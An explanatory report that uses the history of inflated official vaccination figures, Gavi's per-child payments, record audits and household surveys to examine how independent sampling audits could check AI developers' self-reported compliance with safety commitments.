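# Independent sampling audits and self-reported compliance with AI safety commitments

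## What is self-reported compliance, and what would an independent sampling audit add?

Self-reported compliance is a party's own statement that it has kept a commitment. Much of what the public knows about the safety of the most capable AI systems comes from such statements. The developers of these systems promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Mostly, the developers themselves then report whether they did so. In an independent sampling audit, an outsider selects cases by a rule the audited party cannot influence, checks them, and uses the results to draw conclusions about all the cases, including the unchecked ones.

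Global health has had a similar problem with self-reporting for decades. Governments report every year what share of their children they vaccinated, and clinics, districts and ministries all have something to gain from a high figure. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* (Cutts, Izurieta and Rhoda, 2013), a review of vaccination surveys, points out that donors have tied money and new vaccines to coverage, which gives countries a reason to inflate it. An AI developer's incentive to report good results is commercial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading developers, describes a "structural conflict of interest" in which a company competing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release. Unlike the AI industry, global health has long used outside checks, and household surveys often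 find fewer vaccinated children than governments report.

### From tally sheet to national figure

In most countries, health workers first record each vaccine dose as a mark on a tally sheet at the clinic. In *Recording vaccine doses administered*, Higgins-Steele, Shendale and colleagues (2025) examined 51 of these sheets from around the world. Only 17 had a space for the grand total of each dose, and only eight had instructions or a worked example, so many health workers have to work out for themselves how to total the doses.

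Mavimbe, Braa and Bjune (2005), in *Assessing immunization data quality from routine reports in Mozambique*, followed the paper upwards from the clinics of one district, Cuamba. Each month clinic staff added up their tally sheets and copied the totals onto a facility form. A district coordinator merged the facility forms, together with doses from outreach sessions, into a single district form that no longer separated one clinic from another. Provincial staff typed the district totals into a database and sent them to the ministry every quarter. The last step is the same everywhere: once a year, each government reports its figures to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, on a joint form. The central figure is administrative coverage:

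administrative coverage (%) = doses reported ÷ estimated number of children × 100

Clinics report the number of doses, and the number of children usually comes from a census projection, so either figure can be wrong independently of the other. Suppose a district has 1,000 infants, and 900 of them receive the third dose of diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3), the usual measure of a vaccination programme. True coverage is 90%. If clinics count 150 of those doses twice, they report 1,050 doses, and calculated coverage is 105%. If they count correctly but an old census puts the number of infants at 850, calculated coverage is 106%.

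Reported vaccination coverage of 100% or more is common. In Techiman, Ghana, health officials recorded 6,723 third doses in 2015 against a target population of 6,630, or 101.4%. A household survey there early the next year put coverage at 94% (Baguune, Ndago and Adokiya, 2017, *Immunization dropout rate and data quality among children 12–23 months of age*). *Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* (Rau, Lüdecke and colleagues, 2022) found that 998 of 12,621 administrative coverage figures for 2000 to 2019 were 100% or more, and that these came from 104 of the 180 countries that reported administrative figures. WHO's manual for national programmes, *Assessing and improving the accuracy of target population estimates for immunization coverage* (2022), treats coverage far above 100% as evidence of a bad population estimate. Reported doses can also be too low when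 private clinics or charities do not report theirs, according to WHO's *Immunization Analysis and Insights* page.

Errors are harder to catch when the resulting figure is plausible. If only 700 of the 1,000 infants had received the vaccine and clinics had counted 140 doses twice, the district would have reported 84%, and nobody would have had reason to question it. WHO and UNICEF publish their own estimates rather than simply passing on what governments send. According to *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* (Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues, 2021), WHO and UNICEF exclude reports above 100% and unexplained jumps of more than ten percentage points in a year. Otherwise they use the government's figure unless other evidence, usually a household survey, challenges it. The paper also describes a 1998 internal review which found that vaccination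 seemed to be falling worldwide. It wasn't falling, but India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had switched from administrative figures to survey estimates, which were consistently lower, and the three countries were large enough to change the global trend.

### From promise to system card

A developer's claim of compliance refers to a safety commitment, which is a public promise, voluntary or required by law, to do something specific about the risks of its models. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and nine more had joined by July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and reporting publicly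 on what the models can and cannot do.

In May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds.

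A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that have one. Typical capability thresholds concern a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, to carry out cyberattacks or to automate AI research. Before a release, company staff test whether the model is approaching a threshold, sometimes with outside help. Managers weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. The company then publishes a system card or a risk report describing the model's behaviour, the tests and the remaining risks.

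A vaccination report ends in a number that anyone can recalculate, and a result above 100% is visibly wrong, whereas a system card ends in a written judgement that the risk was acceptable, which can't be checked by arithmetic. The commitments behind system cards are often vague as well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. They also point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept those commitments. No body therefore had the role that WHO and UNICEF have for vaccination.

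### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about whether someone kept a commitment falls into three kinds, depending on where the information comes from. The first is the self-report, such as the coverage figure on a government's annual form or a system card's statement that a model stayed below a threshold. It remains a self-report even when an independent researcher collects and grades it. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published, so a zero in their scoring means that they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. A full score likewise rests on what the company chose to write about itself.

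A record audit compares a report with the reporter's own underlying records. Mavimbe and colleagues added up the 2002 tally sheets of the seven clinics that gave vaccinations in Cuamba district and found 3,457 third doses of the DTP-containing vaccine. The clinics' monthly reports for the same year added up to 3,674 doses, and the district's to 3,656. Auditors often express such a comparison as a verification factor, the share of reported doses that they can confirm in clinic records. An auditor at an AI developer could similarly check the test scores in a system card against the logs of the test runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see this sort of material, including governance records and records of how a company allocates its computing power.

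Independent measurement collects new data instead of relying on the reporter's records. In a household vaccination survey, for example, interviewers visit a sample of homes, read each child's vaccination card and question the parents if there is no card. The nearest AI equivalent is a test that outsiders run on the model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems which the developers then fixed. But these tests are only partly independent, because developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that depend on access they grant.

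Ethiopia has all three kinds, and they disagree. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) gives administrative DTP3 coverage for 2015 as 96%. Verification factors for 2013 and 2014 were 0.88 and 0.97, so clinic records supported most of the doses that clinics reported. But a household survey put coverage for 2015 at 53%. The survey may also be wrong, since in three earlier pairs of Ethiopian surveys, each pair about a year apart, the results had differed by 24 points or more. The disagreement is still unresolved. TechNet-21 (2026), an online network for immunization staff, published questions and answers from a July 2026 webinar in which the presenters called the conflict between Ethiopia's surveys "a long standing issue".

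### Error, inflation and lying

A mismatch between a report and the underlying records is weak evidence of dishonesty, because it may be an honest mistake. *Institutionalized data quality assessments* reports that when assessors in Sierra Leone recounted clinics' malaria cases, they found counting errors in 358 of 444 facility checks. These errors, made in compiling the monthly summaries, were by far the most common cause of discrepancies. In Cuamba, Mozambique, health workers complained that their calculators had tiny buttons and screens.

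If such slips are as likely to lower a figure as to raise it, they are random errors and partly cancel out when a district adds up its clinics' figures. One Cuamba clinic reported 288 third doses when its tally sheets showed 356. The largest clinic reported 2,282, which matched its tally sheets.

Systematic inflation is error in one direction. Two other Cuamba clinics reported 109 and 206 third doses, but their tally sheets showed only 19 and 72. The first clinic also reported tuberculosis vaccinations for eight months for which it had no tally sheets. Staff told Mavimbe and colleagues that managers threatened to withhold their salaries if the data did not show them reaching the target, and the researchers attributed most of the over-reporting to that pressure. They also heard that clinics could hardly get a stapler or a folder for their sheets. Health workers may therefore have invented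 the extra doses, or may have given them and lost the sheets, and the records would show the same gap in either case.

Figures can also be inflated without any false entries. At a quarterly meeting in 2003, one clinic in the district showed coverage of 335% for the tuberculosis vaccine. The health worker explained that families from the neighbouring district were using the clinic, and the meeting moved on. Every dose may have been real, but the clinic's numerator included children who were not in its denominator.

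An AI developer could produce the same effect by choosing which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which results to publish. The system card would then give too favorable a picture of the model, even though every sentence in it was true. Brundage and colleagues mention negative findings that a company might soften or withhold, pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and groupthink.

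Lying, which means making a statement one knows to be false, is harder to rule out. Their proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how much confidence each provides. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. But an auditor can often establish that a claim is too favourable without determining why.

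### What a sample adds

How much an auditor can learn from a few cases depends on how they were chosen. Suppose a developer has records of several thousand safety-test runs, and one in ten runs has a serious flaw. If the company picks 20 runs to show an auditor, all 20 can be clean. If the auditor draws 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one flawed run is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The auditor can also use a random sample to estimate how common the flaw is across all the runs, with a stated margin of error. Hand-picked successes can't support that estimate, however many there are. A hand-picked failure is more useful, since one is enough to refute a claim that there are none. Random sampling probably also has a deterrent effect, because a company that can't predict which runs the auditor will draw has a reason to keep all of them in order.

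An audit needs what statisticians call a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Outsiders do not always draw one. Cutts and colleagues describe the traditional vaccination survey, in which interviewers start at the centre of a village, pick a direction at random, choose a house along that line and then work through its neighbours. Central houses may have better access to a clinic, so the method can overstate coverage. The Techiman interviewers also chose households by a walk of this kind, which is a reason to treat their 94% as approximate. Choosing houses at random is also not enough if the sampling frame, the list of cases from which the auditor draws, is out of date. Vaccinators often miss the same people the list omits, such as recent migrants or families in fast-growing settlements. Visiting more households from the same list makes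 the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI developers. Nobody seems to have worked through the analogy in full, and it has obvious weak points. An interviewer can visit a household without going through the clinic whose figures are in question, but an AI developer holds the test logs and unreleased models and would also have to supply the list of cases to sample. Vaccination programmes produce millions of similar events a year, while a developer may make only a handful of major release decisions. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate, whereas whether a child received the third dose is a matter of fact. The following sections test the analogy point by point, starting with its best-documented part, the gap between official vaccination figures and survey findings.

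## How far have official vaccination figures exceeded survey estimates, and did payments cause it?

In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had DTP3, compared with a baseline year. Payments depended on a country's targets for its first two years in the scheme, and after that on results taken from the government's own administrative figures. If a country reported 350,000 vaccinated children, up from 300,000 in its baseline year, the increase was worth $1 million, whether or not anyone had vaccinated the extra 50,000. Because the scheme paid for increases, a country that overstated its total by the same number every year would still have received the right amount, and Gavi overpaid only where the overstatement grew.

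### The Lancet study of 2008

Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared official DTP3 coverage with survey-based estimates for 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. They drew on about 590 surveys, by the count in Roll-Hansen, Cooper and colleagues (2009), *Towards universal childhood immunisation*, a review of the study that Norway's aid agency commissioned from the national statistics office. Even with that many surveys, most countries had none in most years. To fill a missing year, Lim's team combined an earlier survey, a later survey and the administrative figure for the year itself:

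survey coverage in year t = β₀ + β₁ × (earlier survey) + β₂ × (later survey) + β₃ × (administrative coverage in year t) + error

Roll-Hansen and colleagues estimated the weights (the βs) from years in which a survey did exist, separately for each combination of years back and years ahead. To check the method, they set aside a fifth of the survey estimates and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were about as good as those from a standard technique for filling in missing data. The method is weakest after a country's latest survey, when it can miss a sudden improvement. They give the example of Cambodia, where coverage rose steeply between 1999 and 2001, a rise the model would have missed without the surveys from 2001 onwards.

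In 1999, the year Gavi launched, official reports put worldwide DTP3 coverage at 81% and survey-based estimates put it at 69%, according to the University of Washington, where the research team was based. By 2006, the official figure had risen to 90% and the survey-based figure to 74%.

The 51 countries that received Gavi's payments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million. At $20 per additional child, payments based on the survey estimate would have been about $150 million (between $115 million and $184 million).

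Of the 51 countries, six overstated their increase fourfold, ten more than twofold and 23 less than twofold, while eight reported a smaller increase than the surveys indicated. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, but the survey estimates were closer to 50%.

These totals are more reliable than the classification of individual countries. Sudan, for example, is classed among the 23 countries that overstated by less than double. It reported 265,951 additional children, but Roll-Hansen and colleagues point out that the survey-based interval ran from a fall of 203,611 to a rise of 453,767. Sudan's report was therefore consistent with the surveys.

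### Gaps where Gavi paid no reward

Official figures exceeded survey estimates before Gavi existed. *Validity of reported vaccination coverage in 45 countries* (Murray, Shengelia and colleagues, 2003) compared official DTP3 coverage with household surveys from 1990 to 2000. The official figures were higher, and the gap was larger where countries reported higher coverage. Changes in reported coverage over time were not correlated with changes in the surveys, so a reported increase was weak evidence of a real one. Part of the gap may come from the study's method, because its survey figures included only doses given on the schedule WHO recommends, while official tallies also included doses given too early.

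Similar gaps appear in campaigns that hand out vitamin A capsules and deworming tablets, which Gavi's $20 did not cover. *Comparison of administrative and survey data for estimating vitamin A supplementation* (2017) examined campaigns in 12 African countries between 2010 and 2015. Official vitamin A coverage was higher than survey coverage in 47 of 52 campaign rounds, by an average of 16.1 percentage points. For deworming, it was higher in 31 of 34 rounds, by an average of 29.8 points. The vitamin A gap averaged 12 points where workers went door to door and 26 points where families came to a fixed site, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. *Comparison of World Health Organization and Demographic and Health Surveys data* (2020) found that deworming coverage reported to WHO exceeded survey estimates in 32 of 40 districts. The two sources broadly agreed in Burundi but differed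 widely in Myanmar.

In Tanzania, surveys in 2004 and 2006 found that tally sheets overstated vitamin A coverage by only 4–8%, but by 2010 the gap was much larger. *Overestimation of Vitamin A Supplementation Coverage from District Tally Sheets* (Dhillon, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of 1,203 children soon after the June 2010 campaign, in which interviewers showed caretakers sample capsules to help them remember. The survey found vitamin A coverage of 65%, while the tally sheets gave 98.5%. Deworming coverage was 59%, assuming that children who missed the capsule also missed the tablet. A separate national survey put average vitamin A coverage for the year's two rounds at 59.8%, so the low result was probably not peculiar to one sample.

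Dhillon and colleagues suspect mistakes in adding up the tally sheets and an outdated population estimate, projected from the 2002 census. The population estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if the capsule count was right and true coverage was 65%, Tanzania must have had about 50% more young children than projected. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, a population error could plausibly explain the whole gap. *High and equitable mass vitamin A supplementation coverage in Sierra Leone* gives official coverage of 105.1% for a 2011 campaign and survey coverage of 91.6%. The Sierra Leone researchers calculated that the two figures would agree if the country had 14% more young children than the 2004 census projection.

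### Evidence that payments widened the gap

Because a large gap in a paid country could have other causes, Lim and colleagues tested whether the gap widened after a country joined Gavi's scheme. After controlling for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year, they found that the payments were associated with a significantly larger gap. Roll-Hansen and colleagues report that the gap tended to widen more the longer a country was in the scheme, and that the widening was statistically significant in the sixth and seventh years. That timing fits a financial motive, since a false report could earn a reward only from the third year.

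A weakness in the model could also explain it. For the earliest countries to join, the sixth and seventh years fell at the end of the study period, when there was often no later survey to correct the estimate. If vaccination really improved in those years, the official figure would rise and the modelled survey figure would lag behind. Burkina Faso may be an example. It had no survey data between 2003 and 2006, and its official coverage rose above the model's range of likely values.

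The figures for the baseline year are also ambiguous. In some countries, officially reported coverage dipped that year and then climbed above the survey estimates. A low baseline makes later increases look bigger, so the dip could be manipulation. But official and survey figures agreed fairly well in the baseline year, which suggests that some governments were only correcting earlier exaggeration.

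Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, reexamined Gavi's scheme and compared it with a change in how African governments fund schools. The Center for Global Development's summary of their work, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, attributes a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries to Gavi's payments.

School enrolment figures offer a test of the same idea with a different payment. Several African governments abolished primary school fees and gave each school a grant for every pupil it reported. This gave head teachers a reason to report more pupils, while parents answering a survey had none. Sandefur and Glassman compared official figures with 46 surveys from 21 countries. Before fees were abolished, official enrolment was 2.4 percentage points above survey enrolment, and afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. In Kenya, which abolished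 fees in 2003, official enrolment jumped that year while enrolment in two independent series of surveys stayed flat, according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013).

This design, known as difference-in-differences, compares how the gap changed in countries that altered their funding with how it changed over the same period in countries that did not. It removes any constant bias in a country's figures and any trend that all the countries shared. But it can't separate the effect of the grant from the effects of other changes at the same time. For example, free schooling might have led parents to register children who soon stopped attending. Schools would then have honestly reported these children as enrolled, while a survey of attendance would have left them out.

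Sandefur and Glassman argue that governments misreported vaccinations to a foreign donor, whereas schools misreported enrolment to their own governments. An auditor who checked only the education ministry's arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the ministry had added up the schools' false numbers correctly.

### Evidence that payments were not the main cause

If a reward for DTP3 led people to invent doses, the figures for DTP3 should be more inflated than those for vaccines that carried no reward. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), made that comparison in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*. They matched 71 national surveys with the administrative figures for children born in about the same year. For instance, they matched a 2012 survey of one-year-olds with the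 official figure for infants in 2011.

Median official coverage for DTP3 was 27 percentage points higher than survey coverage. For the other four vaccine doses examined, the gap ranged from 26 points for the tuberculosis vaccine to 30 points for the first measles dose, so DTP3 was no more inflated than the rest. The gaps were wider in countries eligible for Gavi's support, but DTP3 resembled the other vaccines there too. Eligible countries are also poorer, and the gap was wider in poorer countries generally. Depending on the vaccine, it was 27 to 34 points in low-income countries and 8 to 15 points in the richest group that could be analysed.

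Another advantage of the comparison over the *Lancet* study is that it needed no modelling. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) criticised the complexity of Lim's methods and raised the possibility that a simple comparison of observed figures would have given the same conclusion. The simple comparison does also show a large gap, although 27 points is probably too high. Dolan and MacNeil used survey results verified from vaccination cards, and they acknowledge that missing or incomplete cards may make survey coverage too low.

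However, the comparison is a weak test of Gavi's payments. It covers children from 2009 to 2013, after Gavi had suspended the scheme and begun to change it. Inflation may also have spread from DTP3 to other vaccines. Infants usually receive DTP and polio vaccine at the same visit, so a clerk who invents a visit to raise the DTP3 count may well record the other doses too. The comparison also measures the size of the gaps in one period, whereas overpayment depended on how the gaps changed. A better test would follow DTP3 and unrewarded vaccines from before the payments began, in countries that did and did not join the scheme.

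Payments are a less convincing explanation for the eight countries that reported too small an increase. According to the Center for Global Development critique, these countries do not fit the picture of a clever, greedy bureaucrat, and both official figures and survey estimates may contain a great deal of error. India did not fit that picture either in 2004, when it reported coverage of 87% to WHO and UNICEF but only 63.6% to Gavi, which was paying. Roll-Hansen and colleagues found that different estimates of the number of infants probably explain some of that difference, but not all.

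Worldwide, official coverage was already 12 points above the survey-based estimate in 1999, and the gap was 16 points in 2006. So at most about a quarter of the 2006 gap had appeared since Gavi's launch, and some of that came from countries outside the scheme. Another Center for Global Development commentary, *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008), similarly notes that researchers had known for years that official figures exceed surveys, in rich countries as well as poor ones. The new finding was how large the overstatement was in the countries Gavi paid.

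Payments probably widened a gap that already existed, but other causes probably account for most of it. Actual vaccination also rose. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to check whether gains in countries eligible for Gavi's support were real, and estimated that DTP vaccination rose by 8.2 percentage points (confidence interval 2.5 to 14.0). This estimate covers Gavi's support as a whole, so it doesn't show the separate effect of the $20 reward, but it does show that real progress and exaggerated reports can occur together.

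Official vaccination figures were too high before payments began, and figures for unrewarded vaccines were just as inflated as those for DTP3. This makes it less reassuring that nobody pays AI developers a fixed sum for each safety test a model passes.

### Innocent causes, and some that are less innocent

Roll-Hansen and colleagues sent researchers to Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia for one to two weeks each to find out where the errors came from. Many of the errors involved no dishonesty.

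Population estimates were a large source of error. When researchers replaced the old estimate of infants in Maputo, Mozambique's capital, with new census data, calculated coverage rose from 66% to 120%. Such errors could by themselves explain a gap that grew over time only if they grew proportionally larger, as may happen each year when estimates are projected from an ageing census. They also affect survey-based totals. Lim's team had to multiply survey coverage by an estimate of the number of children to calculate how many were vaccinated, so if that estimate was too low, the 7.4 million was too low too.

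Clinics also vaccinated children outside their target population, and vaccinating more of these children can widen the gap between official and survey figures. Vaccination is free in Malawi, and mothers from Mozambique often cross the border to have their children vaccinated. The six Malawian districts with the largest gaps all border Mozambique. Older children who catch up on missed doses can also widen the gap if clinics count them with the infants.

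Double counting can happen in several ways. Health workers in Malawi commonly repeat a dose to be safe when a child's vaccination record is lost and nobody is sure which doses the child has had. Some clinics in Mozambique counted all the children's cards before a nurse saw the children, so they recorded vaccinations even for children who did not need one. Other staff filled in tally sheets from memory at the end of the month.

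Some deliberate misreporting had nothing to do with Gavi's $20. Clinics with gas-powered freezers lose vaccine when a gas delivery is late, and staff may hide the waste by reporting doses they never gave. The Norwegian team also warned that employees may report false numbers because they fear their superiors, much as health workers in Cuamba, Mozambique, had described.

Comparisons between official figures and surveys cannot separate these causes, because each cause makes the official figure too high. When the study appeared, Stephen Lim said the team did not know exactly why the gap was so large. The comparisons also cannot show how much of the gap comes from errors in the official figures, because surveys can be wrong too. Parents may forget doses, which makes survey coverage too low. Surveys that interview only women can miss orphans and the children of single fathers. If fewer of those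 children are vaccinated, survey coverage is too high and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### What Gavi did about it

Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008 while outside experts studied the problem. It said it had chosen its original data source deliberately, because managers needed timely figures and its board had wanted to strengthen governments' own data systems instead of building parallel ones. Gavi had been auditing clinic records, but those audits had not detected the gap that the surveys revealed.

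In January 2009 Gavi published a much lower estimate of the overpayments. Gavi said it might have overpaid eight countries by a total of $30–40 million, of which about $33 million was authorised for a single country. It had underpaid another three countries by about $1.5 million. It had found no evidence that anyone had misappropriated funds, and it was still examining four more countries.

The difference arises mainly because Gavi compared governments' figures with WHO and UNICEF estimates, whereas Lim's team compared them with surveys. The WHO and UNICEF estimates are not an independent check, since they normally start from the government's own figure. They tend to lie between the official and survey-based figures. Roll-Hansen and colleagues report that they implied 9.5 million additional children, compared with 13.9 million in official reports and 7.4 million in the survey-based estimate.

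The Norwegian reviewers also agreed with Gavi that Lim's team should not have combined payments for targets with payments for results, since a false report could not have increased the payments for targets. They rejected Gavi's complaint that the study ignored statistical uncertainty, because the study gave a range of $105–175 million for the difference in payments. They still considered the gap between official and survey figures real. The $140 million is therefore best read as the amount by which Gavi's spending exceeded what surveys supported, and it overstates what governments gained by reporting false results.

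In March 2009 Gavi lifted the suspension for all but seven countries. The expert team had advised it to calculate rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates, and to base them on the share of children vaccinated as well as the number. Lim and his co-authors considered their main finding unaddressed, according to Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009). Some governments had the opposite concern. Representatives of developing countries questioned Gavi's reliance on WHO and UNICEF to validate country reports, according to the minutes of its November 2009 board meeting. Sixteen countries qualified for rewards in 2009, half as many as in 2006, according to Gavi's *Country programme update 2009*. Stricter data may be one reason for the fall, but the update does not isolate its effect.

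Gavi later abandoned the $20 scheme. Its 2014 guidelines for a successor programme made performance payments conditional on results and three checks. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, list the checks as WHO and UNICEF estimates, independent assessments of administrative data, and periodic household surveys. The surveys matter most here because the other two checks can still depend heavily on government and clinic records.

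### Has the gap narrowed?

No recent study seems to have repeated the worldwide comparison of official figures with surveys, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed since 2006 or 2013. The partial evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*Insights from 25 Years of Measles and Measles–Rubella Vaccination Campaigns* covers campaigns in WHO's African region from 2001 to 2025. Of 323 campaigns with national figures, 107 reported coverage above 100%, which is impossible, and 21 of those reported more than 110%. The researchers found no significant change in median reported coverage over the years. They did not compare the reports with surveys, so they did not measure the gap directly, but their results give little sign that the underlying problem has gone away.

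Efforts to compare official figures with survey estimates have increased. Countdown to 2030, a research network, worked with Gavi in 2024 to help 26 African countries analyse their routine vaccination data. Analysts checked the completeness and quality of clinic reports and, where feasible, compared the resulting coverage estimates with household surveys. This can reveal discrepancies earlier, especially at local level, but it still depends on infrequent surveys.

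Better records can bring the two sources much closer. In Mozambique, some clinics began recording more detailed information in 2008 instead of relying on tally sheets alone. Roll-Hansen and colleagues found that official and survey figures converged, and attributed this to the new system. A deworming trial in Benin, India and Malawi matched each person's survey answer to their entry in the treatment register. *Individual-level agreement between coverage surveys and treatment registers in mass drug administration* compared 12,162 of these pairs and found disagreement for 6.1% of people in Benin, 4.4% in Malawi and 2.0% in India. Most of the mismatches were people who reported a treatment missing from the register, the reverse of the usual pattern.

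## What do record audits and household surveys each miss?

Before Gavi rewarded a government for vaccinating more children, it sent auditors to recount the doses in clinic records. They used WHO's data quality audit, which consultants had tested in eight countries in 2001. The audit can show that a clinic's reports match its records, but it can't show that the children in those records received the vaccine. A household survey comes closer to that, because interviewers start with the child rather than the clinic's records. But surveys also have errors, which in Ethiopia were so large that nobody could say with confidence what share of children had been vaccinated.

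### How the audit worked

Gavi hired two companies to do the audits. In each country, two outside auditors spent two weeks working with two people from the national vaccination programme to check the previous calendar year's figures.

The auditors could not visit every clinic, so they first drew four districts, giving each a chance of selection proportional to the number of third DTP doses it had reported. A district that reported 20,000 doses was four times as likely to be chosen as one that reported 5,000. This suits an audit of doses, because an error in a large district affects more of them. The auditors then drew six clinics at random from each of the four districts, for a total of 24.

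At each clinic they went through the tally sheets or registers that staff had filled in while vaccinating, and counted the year's third doses again. They compared the result with the clinic's reports in the district office, and then compared the district's total with the figure the health ministry held for it. Together the two comparisons give the district's verification factor:

verification factor = (doses recounted at the six clinics ÷ doses in district files for those clinics) × (doses in district files for all clinics ÷ doses held nationally for the district)

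Suppose the district has 1,000 doses on file for the six clinics and the auditors find records of 850. The district's files show 5,000 doses for all its clinics, but the ministry's figure for the district is 5,250. The verification factor is 0.85 × (5,000 ÷ 5,250), or about 0.81. Clinic records would therefore support about 4,250 of the 5,250 doses in the ministry's figure.

The country's factor was a weighted average of the four districts' factors, and a country needed 0.80 to receive its reward. A country whose average matched the example district would just have passed. Gavi would therefore pay even if auditors could find no record of one in five reported doses. A country that failed had to write a plan for improving its records, and Gavi encouraged it to have a second audit two years later.

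The auditors also scored record-keeping at each level. For instance, they checked whether clinics had kept last year's tally sheets, and they asked health workers to fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children. Only 59% of the workers filled in all 20 correctly.

### What the recounts found

In 2002 and 2003 auditors visited 27 countries. They could not calculate a factor for Nigeria or Sudan, where the district or national data were inadequate. Of the other 25 countries, nine had a factor of 0.85 or more, seven had a factor between 0.70 and 0.84, and nine had a factor below 0.70, with the lowest at 0.40.

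The auditors assessed records at 557 clinics. At 53% of them, the recount came within 15% of the reported figure. Another 7% had reported too few doses, and 40% too many. Of the 223 clinics that over-reported, 120 had records that did not match their reports, 80 were missing records, and the rest had both problems. On average, 89% of the discrepancy arose between the clinic and the district office rather than higher up. A household survey can show that a national figure is too high, but it doesn't provide the detail needed to decide which office to visit first.

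*The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, extended the analysis to 47 audits carried out in 41 countries between 2002 and 2005. The factor was below 0.80 in 46% of the audits. Six of the 21 countries that failed had a second audit, and all six scored higher. Kenya's factor rose from 0.50 to 0.85, and Madagascar's from 0.58 to 1.00.

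The authors, all of whom had worked for Gavi, WHO or the audit companies, are careful not to claim that auditing improved the data. Each sample included so few districts that the margins of error were wide, and the first and second results overlapped in every country except Madagascar. Also, only countries that had failed were audited again, and a country that scores badly partly because of an unlucky sample will tend to do better next time even if nothing has changed. Still, clinics' scores for record-keeping also rose in all six countries, and luck is a less convincing explanation for that.

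### What a recount cannot detect

A recount of tally sheets catches mistakes and made-up numbers that enter the figures after the sheets are filled in. It misses false entries on the sheets themselves, and it penalises clinics for poor filing. For example, two clinics might each report 100 doses. One vaccinated 100 children but then lost its tally sheets, so its verification factor is 0. The other vaccinated 60 children but made 100 marks on its tally sheet, so its factor is 1.

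Some failures in these audits have little to do with vaccination. *Factors that affect immunization data quality in Kabarole District, Uganda* describes a 2016 audit in which 13 of 49 health centres over-reported. The causes included arithmetic errors and missing tally sheets, but auditors sometimes could not see the records because the person in charge had left with the key. Conversely, the Central African Republic had a good verification factor despite low scores for record-keeping at every level of its health system.

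A recount also cannot correct a wrong estimate of the number of children. In 18 of the countries in the 2002–03 audits, some districts reported coverage above 100%.

Auditors also cannot reach every clinic. In nine of the 47 audits, more than a fifth of districts were off limits, usually because of security or terrain. Congo scored 0.92 for 2004, according to a draft audit report for GAVI, but the sample came from only 59% of its districts. If record-keeping is worse in remote or violent places, as seems likely, such a score is too high for the country as a whole.

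### North Korea's near-perfect records

North Korea easily passed the audit of its 2003 figures, with a verification factor of 0.93 (GAVI, 2004). Clinics had sent in every monthly report. The auditors could do a recount at 23 of the 24 clinics, and at 17 of those their numbers matched the clinic's reports month by month. They couldn't do one at the remaining clinic because its books were locked away and nobody had the key. But the auditors also found figures that were suspiciously regular.

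All 11 provinces had DTP3 coverage between 68.03% and 68.18%, and five had exactly 68.13%. Real data vary more than this. Even if every infant in the country had the same chance of receiving the third dose, luck alone would typically shift the figure for the smallest province, with 12,642 infants, by about 0.4 percentage points, which is more than twice the range across all 11 provinces.

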